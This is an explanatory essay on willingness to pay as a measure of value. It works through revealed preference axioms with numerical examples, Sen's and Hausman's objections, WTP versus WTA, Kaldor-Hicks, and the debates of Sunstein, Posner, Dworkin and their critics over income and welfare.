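# Willingness to pay as a measure of value, and the radical critique of it

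## From what people choose to what they prefer

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Economists use it to measure value. A government, for example, adds up what travellers would pay for shorter journeys, or residents for cleaner air, and compares the total with the cost of a project. Economists treat what people pay as evidence of what they want and how strongly they want it, and engineers who train AI systems on human behaviour make a similar inference. Some critics, many of whom draw on Marx, object that the economy itself produces many of these wants, so a measure based on them favours the economic system it is used to judge.

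Suppose a commuter can take a slow train for 5 euros or a fast one, twenty minutes quicker, for 9. She takes the fast one. An economist at the transport ministry can get from her ticket to a claim about public value in four steps:

1. The choice shows a ranking. She prefers the fast train at 9 euros to the slow train at 5.
2. The sum shows the strength of the preference. Twenty minutes are worth at least 4 euros to her.
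3. Satisfying the preference benefits her. Her life goes better with the fast train and 4 euros less in her purse.
4. Adding the sums shows what is best for society. If everyone who would use a new line would together pay more for the time saved than the line costs, the country should build it.

Each step needs a premise that the step before it does not supply, so a person can get off at any point.

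"Liberal economist" here means someone, of any party, who takes people's own wants as the standard of value. Liberal economists accept the first three steps for most ordinary purchases, with exceptions for mistakes. They disagree among themselves about the fourth, because adding one person's euros to another's requires judging how much each person's gains count. Radical economists hold that economic institutions form the wants by which people judge those institutions. They mostly accept step 1 (the commuter did pick the fast train), and they can grant that her 4 euros indicate something about how strongly she preferred it. They dispute step 3, and therefore step 4. If high rents pushed her out to a distant suburb and her employer fixed the hour at which she must arrive, her payment may be poor evidence that an economy with those rents and hours serves her well.

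### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A choice is the act of taking one option when others are available, and a revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from such an act. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Preference, choice and welfare can differ widely, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while wishing she did not want it.

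Economists represent preferences as utility, a number for each option. In *The New Science of Pleasure*, McFadden (2013) recounts that Jeremy Bentham in 1789 thought of utility as pleasure and the absence of pain, with an intensity and a duration, and that Francis Edgeworth in 1881 imagined an instrument that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Utility of that kind is cardinal, meaning that the size of the gap between two numbers carries information. Twentieth-century economists weakened it to an ordinal index, in which only the order counts. The commuter's preference for the fast train over the slow one can be recorded as 2 and 1 or, equally well, as 200 and 1. Because an ordinal ranking contains no strengths of preference, step 2 of the four steps requires a measure of strength from somewhere else, and money is the usual candidate.

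The older economists accepted that people sometimes buy things that are not good for them. Frank Taussig, whom McFadden quotes, conceded in 1912 that people buy foolish and harmful things, but held that economists "must accept the consumer as the final judge". W. H. Hutt named this attitude consumer sovereignty in *Economists and the Public* (1936). The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* separates two uses of the term. In the descriptive use, it means that production in a market economy follows what consumers want. In the normative use, which matters more here, it means that people ought to judge an economy by how well it satisfies its consumers' wants.

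Consumer sovereignty is different from support for free markets, though the two are easily confused. A planning office could use a questionnaire to find out what people want and produce exactly that, which would satisfy consumer sovereignty without any market choice. If it instead produced whatever suited its own goals and sold the output at market-clearing prices, people would have free choice without sovereignty. The entry also gives the example of a television viewer who thinks he votes for programmes by watching them, when the sponsor is looking at sales of the advertised product. The principle also includes no rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so someone who accepts it still needs something more for step 4.

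### Samuelson's project

Step 1 has had more formal attention than the other three combined, and most of that work descends from a paper Paul Samuelson published in 1938. Economists at the time widely believed that utility could not be measured, and Samuelson concluded that economics had poor empirical foundations. His aim was "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" (quoted in Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). He wanted to replace it with conditions on choices themselves, which anyone with a record of prices and purchases could check.

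His condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a different one, she must never buy the second basket when she could afford the first.

The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time, so a shopper can obey it and still reveal a preference for x over y, for y over z and for z over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that rules out such circles of any length, and he proved that choices which obey it have exactly the same consequences for demand as maximising an ordinal utility function. Samuelson's weaker condition had missed one of those consequences. In 1938 he had written that he could not see why it was an important problem, but after Houthakker's proof he said that he had always wanted a theory with the full set. Beck notes that economists who set out to remove utility and preference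 from their subject ended up with tools for constructing utility functions from choice data.

The version that most tests now use is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which also allows a shopper to be indifferent between baskets. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set it out as follows. On occasion t the prices are pₜ and the shopper buys the basket xₜ. The product pₜ · y is what some basket y costs at those prices, that is, each quantity times its price, summed. Then

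- xₜ is revealed preferred to y if pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · y, so that y cost no more than what she bought;
- xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to y if pₜ · xₜ > pₜ · y, so that y was cheaper.

Strict revealed preference relies on the assumption that people prefer more to less. If y cost less than xₜ, the buyer could have had y and a little more of everything, but she still chose xₜ, so we infer that she strictly prefers xₜ to y. A record of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if it contains no chain in which x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on up to a last basket that is strictly revealed preferred to x₁.

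Anyone who maximises a utility function and wants more will pass. A forbidden chain would make the utility of x₁ greater than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967: for any finite record that passes, there is a continuous utility function, rising in every good, under which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford. His theorem also turns the test into a computation. The record passes exactly when one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

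uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility to the shopper of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The last factor is how much more the other basket would have cost at that day's prices. So the other basket may be better than the one she bought, but by no more than the extra money was worth to her, and if it would have cost less, it has to be worse. A computer can search for such numbers by linear programming. Given these numbers, the utility of any basket x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all the occasions.

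The test depends on the assumption that people want more. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it every record of purchases would pass, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

### Bread and tea

A shopper goes out twice with 10 to spend. On the first trip bread costs 1 and tea costs 2, and she buys 2 units of bread and 4 of tea. On the second trip the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 units of bread and 2 of tea. The table shows the cost of each basket at each set of prices, along with a third basket discussed below.

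| Basket (bread, tea) | Cost at bread 1, tea 2 | Cost at bread 2, tea 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |
| (6, 2) | 10 | 14 |

On the first trip she could have bought (4, 2) for 8, but she spent 10 on (2, 4). On the second she could have bought (2, 4) for 8, but she spent 10 on (4, 2). Each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so no stable ranking fits her choices. Afriat's inequalities cannot be satisfied either. For the first trip, the utility of (4, 2) must be lower than that of (2, 4) by at least 2λ₁; for the second, the utility of (2, 4) must be lower than that of (4, 2) by at least 2λ₂. Both cannot hold when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. Her behaviour is odd even without the algebra, since on each trip she bought more of whichever good had become more expensive.

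Now suppose she had bought (6, 2) on the first trip, also for 10. It is still strictly revealed preferred to (4, 2), which cost 8. But on the second trip (6, 2) would have cost 14, more than she had, so buying (4, 2) that day no longer contradicts her first choice. Utilities of 3 for (6, 2) and 0 for (4, 2), with both λs equal to 1, satisfy the inequalities.

A record that passes can still leave most of the ranking undetermined. On neither trip could she afford 11 bread with no tea, or 4 of each. With the numbers just given, Afriat's formula assigns 4 to the all-bread basket and 2 to the mixed one. But a utility of 1 for (6, 2), with λ₁ at one half and everything else unchanged, fits her two purchases equally well and reverses the ranking, since the all-bread basket then gets 1.5 and the mixed one still gets 2. An economist who wants to know how she ranks baskets she has never had the chance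 to buy needs either many more observations or an assumption about the shape of her tastes.

### A test on 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested how close real people come to passing, using an unusually broad sample, in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2014. The 1,182 participants were adults from an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each made 25 decisions. For each one, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant clicked on a point along it to divide an endowment between two accounts. The slope of the line acted as a price ratio, so a point in the first account might be cheap on one line and expensive on the next. At the end the computer picked one decision at random, then one of the two accounts with equal odds, and the participant received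 what that account held, at 0.25 euros a point. A bold participant could satisfy GARP by putting everything in the cheaper account each time, and a cautious one could satisfy it by always splitting the points equally.

GARP is pass or fail, so the researchers used a score that Afriat had proposed for near misses. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of each budget left after cutting a person's budgets just enough to remove the contradictions. The bread and tea shopper's original purchases would score 0.8, because once each budget is cut from 10 to 8, the rival basket no longer counts as cheaper than what she could spend. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, a cut of about 12 per cent. The cut needed was 3.3 percentage points larger for participants with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points larger for the less educated than for the better educated, 2.4 points larger for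 women than for men, and 5.1 points larger for older people than for the young. In an earlier laboratory study with students and staff at Berkeley, the average over 50 decisions was 0.954.

So most people nearly have a stable ranking, at least for small gambles on a screen. The scores also seem to reflect more than how people handle such gambles. Households held 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person who ran their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of general decision-making ability. The finding is a correlation, the sample was modest (517 households in the main estimate) and wealth was self-reported. Adding further controls, such as income in earlier years, barely changed the estimate.

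A high score is less of an achievement than it sounds, though. Someone who puts every point into the same account in all 25 decisions gets a perfect 1, because her choices maximise a utility function that counts only that account. Yet the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and on many budget lines hers is the more expensive one, so she could have a better gamble from the same budget. Twenty-nine participants behaved almost exactly like this. To catch such cases, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice to each person's record, with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. This second test assumes that nobody has a reason to care which of two equally likely accounts pays, a standard that the researchers supplied and could not have derived from the choices.

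### What consistency leaves out

Choices that follow any complete and consistent ranking will pass GARP, whatever the ranking puts highest and however the person came by it. Three shoppers might have identical receipts for bread and tea, though one grew up drinking tea, another took it up on a doctor's advice, and the third has seen a tea company's advertisements every evening for ten years. The same inequalities hold for all three. If an advertising campaign gave someone a firm new taste, her purchases after the change would be as consistent as those before it. The change could produce a contradiction only in a record that covered both periods.

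For the same reason, a failed test is ambiguous. The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) may have had a clear ranking on each trip and changed her mind in between. GARP tests both whether preferences are consistent and whether they stay the same over time, so a contradiction does not show which condition failed.

McFadden writes utility as U(x, z, r), where x is the basket, z covers such things as the buyer's experience, information and social surroundings, and r stands for the personal characteristics that shape her tastes. He notes that most textbooks leave z and r out of the formula. The standard theory assumes that r does not depend on the person's opportunities or choices, which he calls the "fundamental consumer sovereignty assumption". Hutt's principle has the same name but is a standard for judging economies, whereas McFadden's assumption is a claim about cause and effect and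 could be false. It is also very nearly the claim that radical economists deny when they argue that production creates the wants it satisfies. GARP scores cannot settle that dispute.

### Sen's objections

Amartya Sen has argued for several decades, on several different grounds, against inferring preferences from choices. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that revealed preference theory relies on the idea it was meant to do without, that of a preference underlying the choice. If "she prefers x" meant only "she chose x", there would be no reason to expect her next choice to be consistent with her last one. The theory's axioms seem reasonable because we imagine that a person's choices reflect a lasting ranking.

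Twenty years later, Sen (1993) went further in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that one cannot even say whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's goals, values or norms. His best-known example, which also appears in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, is a guest at a table with one apple left. She takes nothing out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. These choices are inconsistent by the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, even though she is being polite and reasoning soundly.

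An economist can save the axiom here by describing the options more finely. Taking the last apple is then a different option from taking an apple when others remain, so her choices never conflicted. But an economist who may redescribe options after the event can save the axiom in every case, including that of the bread and tea shopper, since "tea on a Tuesday" could be a different good from "tea on a Friday". Redescription needs some limit, and Sen's point was that setting one requires knowing what the person cares about.

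The objection most relevant to value comes from Sen (1977), who distinguished sympathy from commitment in *Rational Fools*. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reproduces his illustration, in which someone who is made ill by the thought of others being tortured, and acts to stop it, is acting from sympathy, while someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks it is wrong and acts to stop it, is acting from commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

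Suppose the company running the slow train has sacked its striking staff, and the commuter pays the extra 4 euros to avoid giving it her custom. She has no use for the twenty minutes she saves. If the boycott eases her distress, she is acting from sympathy, and her payment still buys her something. If it does nothing for her and she boycotts because she thinks she ought to, the ministry can correctly infer that she ranks the fast train first (step 1), but it would be wrong to enter 4 euros as a benefit to her (step 3). Sen complained, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reprints, that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He proposed a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings, so that a person can prefer to have preferences other than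 the ones she acts on.

How serious this problem is surely depends on the purchase. Commitment seems to play little part in buying a loaf of bread, but it plays a large part in donating to charity, and probably in what people say they would pay to save a forest they will never visit.

### Choice and belief, and the reply from prediction

Sen's boycotter example does not undermine step 1. Hausman (2000) challenges that step in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* and concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. The difficulty is that a choice results from a preference and a belief together. Beck gives an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado. An observer who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would wrongly predict what Sam will choose to eat next. Likewise, the commuter may have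 taken the fast train without knowing that engineering works would make it the slower of the two that morning.

Consumer theory usually avoids the problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about what they buy. This is nearly true for bread. *Consumer Sovereignty* lists markets where it is not, including medicines and complicated durable goods, and adds that a single error can be disastrous when buying a house or having a dangerous operation. A defensible version of step 1 would therefore be that a choice shows how a person ranks the options as she believes them to be. The amendment is small, but it means that purchase records alone are not enough, because someone also has to find out what the buyer believed.

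Many economists reply to both Sen and Hausman that they never claimed to describe what goes on in people's minds. Irving Fisher wrote in 1892 that economists should develop the idea of utility only as far as it helps explain economic facts, and leave the building of a psychology to others. In the modern version of this reply, which Beck illustrates from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, economists fit a utility function to the choices people have made from some sets of options and use it to forecast their choices from others. "Preference" is then shorthand for a pattern in those choices. The forecast is the same whether the commuter wants the twenty minutes or is boycotting the other company, provided that she does the same next week. Thoma has also defended this usage because it spares economists from taking sides in disputed psychology and lets one theory cover people who reach their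 decisions in quite different ways.

Beck disagrees, arguing that we can get the same advantages by treating a preference as a mental state and defining it by what it does, without any commitment about how the brain produces it. He also emphasizes the point about belief, since forecasts go wrong as soon as beliefs change, as Sam's would on the first taste. And if a preference is just a pattern of choice, then saying that the commuter took the fast train because she preferred it means only that she took it because she took it. Economists do explain choices by preferences, and they seem to mean more than that.

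The economists' reply is a fair defence of forecasting when beliefs and circumstances hold steady. A railway that wants to know how many tickets it will sell at 9 euros can ignore most of what Sen and Hausman wrote. But the ministry wants to say that the new line would make people better off, and a regularity in ticket sales gives no reason to think that anyone's life goes better when the regularity continues. An economist who relies only on prediction keeps step 1 but can no longer get to step 3. To get there, she has to use "preference" to mean something in a person that can matter to how that person's life goes. Preferences in this sense have causes, and a radical economist may reasonably ask what they were.

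## Willingness to pay as a measure of strength

To decide on the new line, the ministry has to compare the commuter's gain with its cost and with what other people stand to gain or lose. Economists use money to measure both the strength of one person's preference (step 2) and the total across people (step 4). Money works fairly well as a measure for one person's choices, but much less well when officials use it to compare two people with different incomes.

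### Two sums of money

Write u(y, 0) for the commuter's utility when she has an income of y and only the slow train, and u(y, 1) for her utility when she has the same income and the fast train as well. Her WTP for the fast train is the payment that would leave her exactly as well off as she was without it:

u(y − WTP, 1) = u(y, 0).

Willingness to accept, or WTA, is the least money she would take to go without the fast train. It is the sum that would make her as well off without the train as she would have been with it:

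u(y + WTA, 0) = u(y, 1).

Economists call the first sum the compensating variation of an improvement, because paying it would cancel her gain. They call the second the equivalent variation, because that much cash would do her as much good as the improvement. For a change that makes her worse off, the compensating variation is instead what she would accept to put up with it, and the equivalent variation is what she would pay to prevent it.

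Nobody can pay more than she has, so Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, caps a person's WTP at her entire wealth, however large the benefit. WTA has no such limit, since she might refuse any sum to give up her eyesight. For small things like a train journey, WTP and WTA should in theory be nearly equal, because having 4 euros more or less hardly changes what a euro is worth to her.

### Adding the sums

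The commuter paid 4 euros extra for the fast train, but suppose she would have paid up to 6. Her consumer surplus is the 2-euro difference between her WTP and what she paid. If the railway knows how many tickets it would sell at each price, it can draw a demand curve, and the area below the curve and above the actual price is the travellers' total surplus. This measure is exact only if a change in income would not alter how many fast tickets people buy, but the error is usually slight for small purchases.

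A new line also harms some people, at least those who pay taxes for it and never use it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate everyone who loses and still come out ahead. Suppose the line is worth 300 euros a year to each of 2,000 travellers and costs taxpayers 400,000 euros a year. Its noise also disturbs 50 households beside the track, each of which would accept 1,000 euros a year to put up with it. The gains total 600,000 euros a year and the losses 450,000, so the line passes.

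But nobody has to pay the 50 households anything. Vilfredo Pareto's older standard counted a change as an improvement only if it left someone better off and nobody worse off, which would rule out nearly every railway. A project that passes the Kaldor-Hicks test is only a potential Pareto improvement, meaning it would meet Pareto's standard if the winners did compensate the losers. Government cost-benefit analysis mostly applies the Kaldor-Hicks test by adding up the benefits, subtracting the costs and favouring projects with a positive balance.

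### Where the numbers come from

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging its spending, starts from market prices and uses other methods where a good has no price or a misleading one. An analyst can estimate a park's value from how much extra buyers pay for houses near parks, or from the time and fares visitors spend getting to it.

A statistician can estimate the value of travel time from choices like the commuter's by fitting a formula to records of many travellers who faced different fares and journey times. The formula predicts which train each traveller will take. If utility in the fitted formula falls by 0.3 for each extra euro and by 0.06 for each extra minute, a minute is worth 0.06 ÷ 0.3, or 0.20 euros, and twenty minutes are worth 4 euros. The units of utility cancel in the division, so the statistician doesn't need to know what a unit of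 utility is.

Economists look at wages to put a value on safety. If workers will take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra 600 dollars, then 10,000 such workers receive a total of 6 million dollars for one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It adds up payments for many small risks and is not a price any worker accepted for her life. Bar-Gill notes that wages reflect the premium demanded by the marginal employee, the one who would only just take the job. If such workers are poorer than most people, the figure will understate what the average person would pay for safety.

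Where there is no behaviour to observe, economists ask people directly. A common format is an imaginary referendum, in which respondents say whether they would vote for a programme that raised their taxes by a stated amount. *Reliability and Replication of Split-Sample Hypothesis Tests* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists think this format gives people a reason to answer honestly, provided that the payment would be compulsory and the survey could affect the decision. But a single yes or no contains little information, so the estimates can be imprecise. Formats that begin from a suggested figure may also pull answers towards it. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) tries to remove this bias from valuations of health. HM Treasury tells analysts to use such surveys only when they lack robust evidence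 from behaviour.

A small classroom survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates the difficulties. In *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, Sunstein (2007) reports asking about 35 Harvard Law School students how much they would add to their yearly water bills to cut a cancer risk from arsenic from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 600,000. The median answer was 50 dollars. He asked the same number of students how much they would want off their bills to let the risk rise from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 500,000, and the median was 100 dollars. Sunstein treats the difference in risk as 1 in 100,000, which gives values of 5 million and 10 million dollars for a statistical life. The difference is really 1 in 3 million, so the answers imply 150 million and 300 million. Probably few of the students worked this out either, and I would not read much into answers about risks this small. The doubling is harder to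 dismiss because it does not depend on the arithmetic.

### The case for asking what people would pay

If a ministry asked residents whether they wanted faster trains, cleaner air and quieter streets, most would say yes to all three, and the ministry would not know which to do first. Asking how much they would pay for each makes them weigh it against everything else the money could buy. The ministry has to make the same comparison, because it cannot spend the same money on both rails and hospitals. A vote also forces a choice, but it counts mild and strong preferences equally, so a car park that 51 residents slightly prefer beats a playground that 49 badly want. Willingness to pay can at least reflect that difference in strength.

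People also know things about their own lives that no ministry could find out. The commuter may know that twenty minutes decides whether she collects her son before the nursery closes, and her choice of ticket reflects that without anyone having to ask her. Brennan (2014), in *Behavioral economics and policy evaluation*, worries that economists who give up WTP because people make mistakes will end up replacing this scattered information with central judgements. He considers several alternatives, including valuing policies after they take effect and deciding them by direct democracy, and finds conceptual or practical limits in each.

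Willingness to pay also respects the person. An official who thinks opera is worth more than football, or that people ought to care more about their teeth, has no authority over the commuter's decision about her ticket, and the commuter needs nobody's approval for her reasons. In *Willingness To Pay*, Sunstein (2025) defends willingness to pay and willingness to accept as the best and most administrable ways to capture how goods affect people's welfare, though he grants that they are imperfect. In *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay*, posted in April 2026, he adds autonomy to welfare as a ground for the measure. He gives it two cheers, possibly two and a half, and calls its use "a precious human achievement".

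Sunstein withholds the rest of the third cheer mainly because of what he calls miswanting. His short essay *Miswanting* (July 2026) distinguishes the welfare people expect when they decide from the welfare they later experience. Someone may buy a car without realising how soon she will stop noticing it, or pay too much to remove a tiny risk because a recent disaster is on her mind. People also overlook fees that sellers hide, and put too little weight on next year. His 2007 article illustrates what can result with two characters. Wilson, a rich New Yorker, would pay a million dollars for a summer house in Aspen that she would hardly use, while Andrews, who is poor, will not pay 600 dollars for health insurance that would greatly improve her life. Sunstein also allows that people may want little because they have adapted to having little.

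These are reasons to doubt step 3, the move from satisfying a preference to benefiting the person. Sunstein accepts them to the extent that, where WTP and welfare diverge, he says governments should drop WTP and look directly at what improves people's lives, provided they are confident that they know better. Brennan's worry is strongest against that condition. Andrews's case is convincing because Sunstein stipulates that she would be better off insured. An official has to find out whether that is true of several million people, some of whom may have good reasons for keeping their 600 dollars.

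### One gain, two incomes

Even if everyone were well informed, wanted only things that would benefit them, and knew exactly how much each thing would benefit them, money could still be a poor measure of whose gain is larger.

Economists commonly assume that an extra euro is worth less to a person the more she has. A simple way to write this is to let utility equal the natural logarithm of income, so that each 1 per cent rise in income adds about the same amount of utility at every level. Let some project, say a cleaner street, add a further gain of g. The most that a person with income y would pay for it is the sum m that just cancels the gain:

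ln(y − m) + g = ln(y), so m = y × (1 − e^−g).

Suppose the project would bring a gain of 0.01 to a woman with an income of 10,000, and a different project would bring a gain of 0.001 to a man with an income of 200,000. She would pay at most 10,000 × (1 − e^−0.01), or about 99.50, and he would pay at most 200,000 × (1 − e^−0.001), or about 199.90. She would pay only about half as much as he would, although her gain is ten times as large. If the projects cost the same and the ministry can afford only one, an analyst who ranks them by WTP will choose his.

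For small gains the formula comes to roughly m = y × g. Adding up bids is therefore close to multiplying each person's gain by their income and adding the results, which counts his gains twenty times as heavily as hers. For one person whose income stays the same, the multiplier is constant, so her bids rank her own small gains correctly and are nearly proportional to them. Her bids for large gains are not proportional. At an income of 10,000, she would bid 6,321 for a gain of 1 but only 8,647 for a gain of 2, because she is running out of money.

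The same assumptions give a WTA of y × (e^g − 1), which for the woman is about 100.50, only 1 per cent above her WTP. For income effects to make WTA double WTP, as it was among Sunstein's students, e^g would have to be 2, which means a person would have to be willing to pay half their income. The students were offering only 50 dollars, so something else must explain their answers. The usual candidate is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Sunstein says in his 2025 work that nobody yet fully understands the gap.

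Bar-Gill estimates how badly differences in wealth can mislead officials when the people affected do not pay for the policy. In American data, someone at the seventieth percentile of wealth has 14.7 times as much as someone at the thirtieth, though both are near the middle of the distribution. Using a utility function that, like the one above, makes extra money worth less to those who have more, he finds that the richer person can outbid the poorer one even when the poorer person's project would bring between 14 and 200 times the benefit, depending on the scale of the projects. Governments do use bids that vary with income. Bar-Gill notes that the US Department of Transportation values an hour saved more highly for passengers on planes and high-speed trains than for those on intercity buses, and explains that the plane and train passengers are richer.

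### Posner and Dworkin

An economist could accept all this and say that WTP was never meant to measure utility. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, took something like this view in the late 1970s. He argued that courts should aim to maximise wealth, meaning the total value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for things or, if they already own them, what they would sell them for. In *Economic Analysis of Law* he imagined a scarce hormone that a poor family needs to save their child from dwarfism and a rich family wants to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. Posner accepted that the hormone was more valuable, in his sense of the word, to the rich family, even though it would bring more happiness to the poor one.

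Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his example, Derek is poor and ill and owns a book that is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for the book because he might read it one day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation, society is a dollar wealthier by Posner's definition. Dworkin could see no respect in which it was better. He thought the extra dollar of wealth had no value at all, rather than some value that other considerations outweighed.

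Posner's main answer was that people tacitly consent to rules that maximise wealth, because over a lifetime they can expect to gain more from such rules than they lose. That may be true of someone with average prospects, but Derek has less reason to agree, since such rules tend to move things towards whoever can bid more. I think Dworkin wins this exchange, and most later writers on both sides seem to take his conclusion for granted. Sunstein cites him in saying that no plausible argument makes WTP important in itself, and Bar-Gill treats it purely as a proxy for utility. Because a proxy can be better in some settings than in others, the debate then moved to where WTP is a good one.

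### Paretoville

Sunstein's 2007 article begins with the cases that most favour willingness to pay, set in an imaginary city called Paretoville where everyone has the same income and wealth. If its citizens know what they are buying and will pay at most 50 dollars to remove a risk, the government does not help them by removing it and charging them 80 dollars.

He then argues that equality matters less to this conclusion than one might expect. Suppose some people will pay only 60 dollars for a health plan because they are poor, but would pay 120 if they were twice as wealthy. Making them buy it for 120 would still harm them, since they have more urgent uses for the money, and the remedy for their poverty is more money. This case is realistic, because people often pay for the rules that protect them. When American states introduced compensation for injured workers, the wages of nonunion workers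 fell by almost exactly the expected value of the new benefit. Water companies also pass the cost of cleaner water on to their customers.

Sunstein argues that WTP is a poor guide to welfare when other people bear most of the cost. A rule might remove a 1 in 50,000 risk from drinking water at a cost of 50 dollars a head. The people it protects would each pay up to 20 dollars for this, but they bear only a tenth of the cost. The water companies' owners and staff bear the rest. The rule fails the Kaldor-Hicks test by 30 dollars a head, yet each person protected pays 5 dollars for something worth 20 to her. If she is poor and the owners are rich, her gain in welfare may well be larger than their loss. Sunstein thinks that California's rules on air pollution may have worked like this. Buyers of new cars paid between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars for cleaner engines, while the poorest neighbourhoods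 saw the largest improvements in their air. He admits that these facts do not prove an overall gain in welfare.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman replied to Sunstein in the same volume with *Wasting Away in Paretoville* (2007). They welcomed his conclusion that inefficient rules can improve welfare, but thought he should have gone further. Paretoville, they argue, has no public goods or externalities, and its people are impossibly well informed, whereas public policy is mostly about goods that people cannot buy separately. If John wants to buy one Iraq war and Cindy wants none, no purchase can satisfy them both. Heinzerling and Ackerman also object that Sunstein asks what victims of pollution would pay to stop it but never what polluters would pay to continue, although the theory of WTP doesn't settle which side holds the rights to begin with. And they think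 that once he allows comparisons of welfare between people, the whole theory of efficiency fails, and he should give up cost-benefit analysis too.

Sunstein differs most sharply with Heinzerling and Ackerman over poor countries. He compares two programmes that cost 600 dollars each. One removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for fifty poor people in India, who would each pay 20 dollars for it. The other removes the same risk for fifty rich people in France, who would each pay 350. The French group would pay 17,500 dollars in total and the Indian group 1,000, but he sees no reason to think the French programme does more good. He also thinks the Indian government should not use French or American valuations of risk when it sets safety rules, because Indian workers would then pay more for safety than it is worth to them. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that it would be more natural to conclude that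 rich countries should send much more aid.

Sunstein's advice to the Indian government is right if Indian workers will bear the cost, and nothing in the case for aid contradicts it. Bar-Gill's model supports him. When the people affected pay for a policy, their own bids are informative, because a poor person's low bid reflects what she would have to go without. Replacing it with a national average could make someone at the thirtieth percentile of wealth pay up to 9.38 times what the benefit is worth to him. But Heinzerling and Ackerman are right that few public decisions fit this case. The new railway line affects travellers who benefit, taxpayers who may never use it and neighbours who live with the noise, and each group includes people of all incomes. The defence of WTP in Paretoville is not much help for such a project.

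### Leaving it to the tax system

Economists usually reply that the ministry should choose projects by unweighted WTP and leave inequality to taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules redistribute income no better than the income tax does, and typically less efficiently. A rule that favours people with low incomes weakens the incentive to earn more, as an income tax does, and also leads to an inefficient amount of whatever it regulates.

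The two projects above illustrate this reply. Suppose the ministry chooses the rich man's project and he pays the poor woman 101. Her utility rises by slightly more than the 0.01 that her own project would have given her, and he still gains about 0.0005. Both are better off than if the ministry had chosen her project. The reply is therefore correct if he actually pays her. If he does not, the ministry has chosen a gain of 0.001 over one of 0.01.

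Sunstein agrees that redistributive taxation is the best response, but observes that the political system often blocks it, and that officials must then choose between the status quo and a rule that is inefficient but does more good. He also warns that redistribution can weaken incentives. Heinzerling and Ackerman call that claim familiar and undocumented, and point out that the American economy grew by 3.7 per cent a year between 1950 and 1963, when the top rate of income tax was 91 per cent. Their figures show that growth and very high top rates can go together, but too much else was different in those years to tell what effect the rates had. Bar-Gill adds that if officials follow bids and nobody compensates the poor, the wealth gap can widen, making the next round of bids a worse guide than the last.

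A related reply is that it makes no sense to give things to people who would only sell them. On the economics site Econlib, Scott Sumner imagined in 2018 that he would pay $1 for an apple and Bill Gates would pay $2, though Sumner enjoys apples more. If a planner gave Sumner the apple, he could sell it to Gates for $1.50 and both would be happier. This is a good argument against handing out apples and forbidding resale. But the planner's gift still helps Sumner, who ends up with $1.50 when an ordinary auction would have left him with nothing. People also can't resell their share of clean air or a safer junction.

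### Robbins's doubt

The comparison between the two projects assumed that the woman's gain of 0.01 and the man's gain of 0.001 are on the same scale. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economists have no scientific way to establish this. Nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, and if the man insists that he enjoys a euro as intensely as any pauper does, no experiment can refute him. On this view, saying that she gains more is an ethical judgement, which economists may make as citizens but should not present as a finding. Kaldor and Hicks designed their test partly to avoid this problem, because the test only requires knowing whether the winners could compensate the losers.

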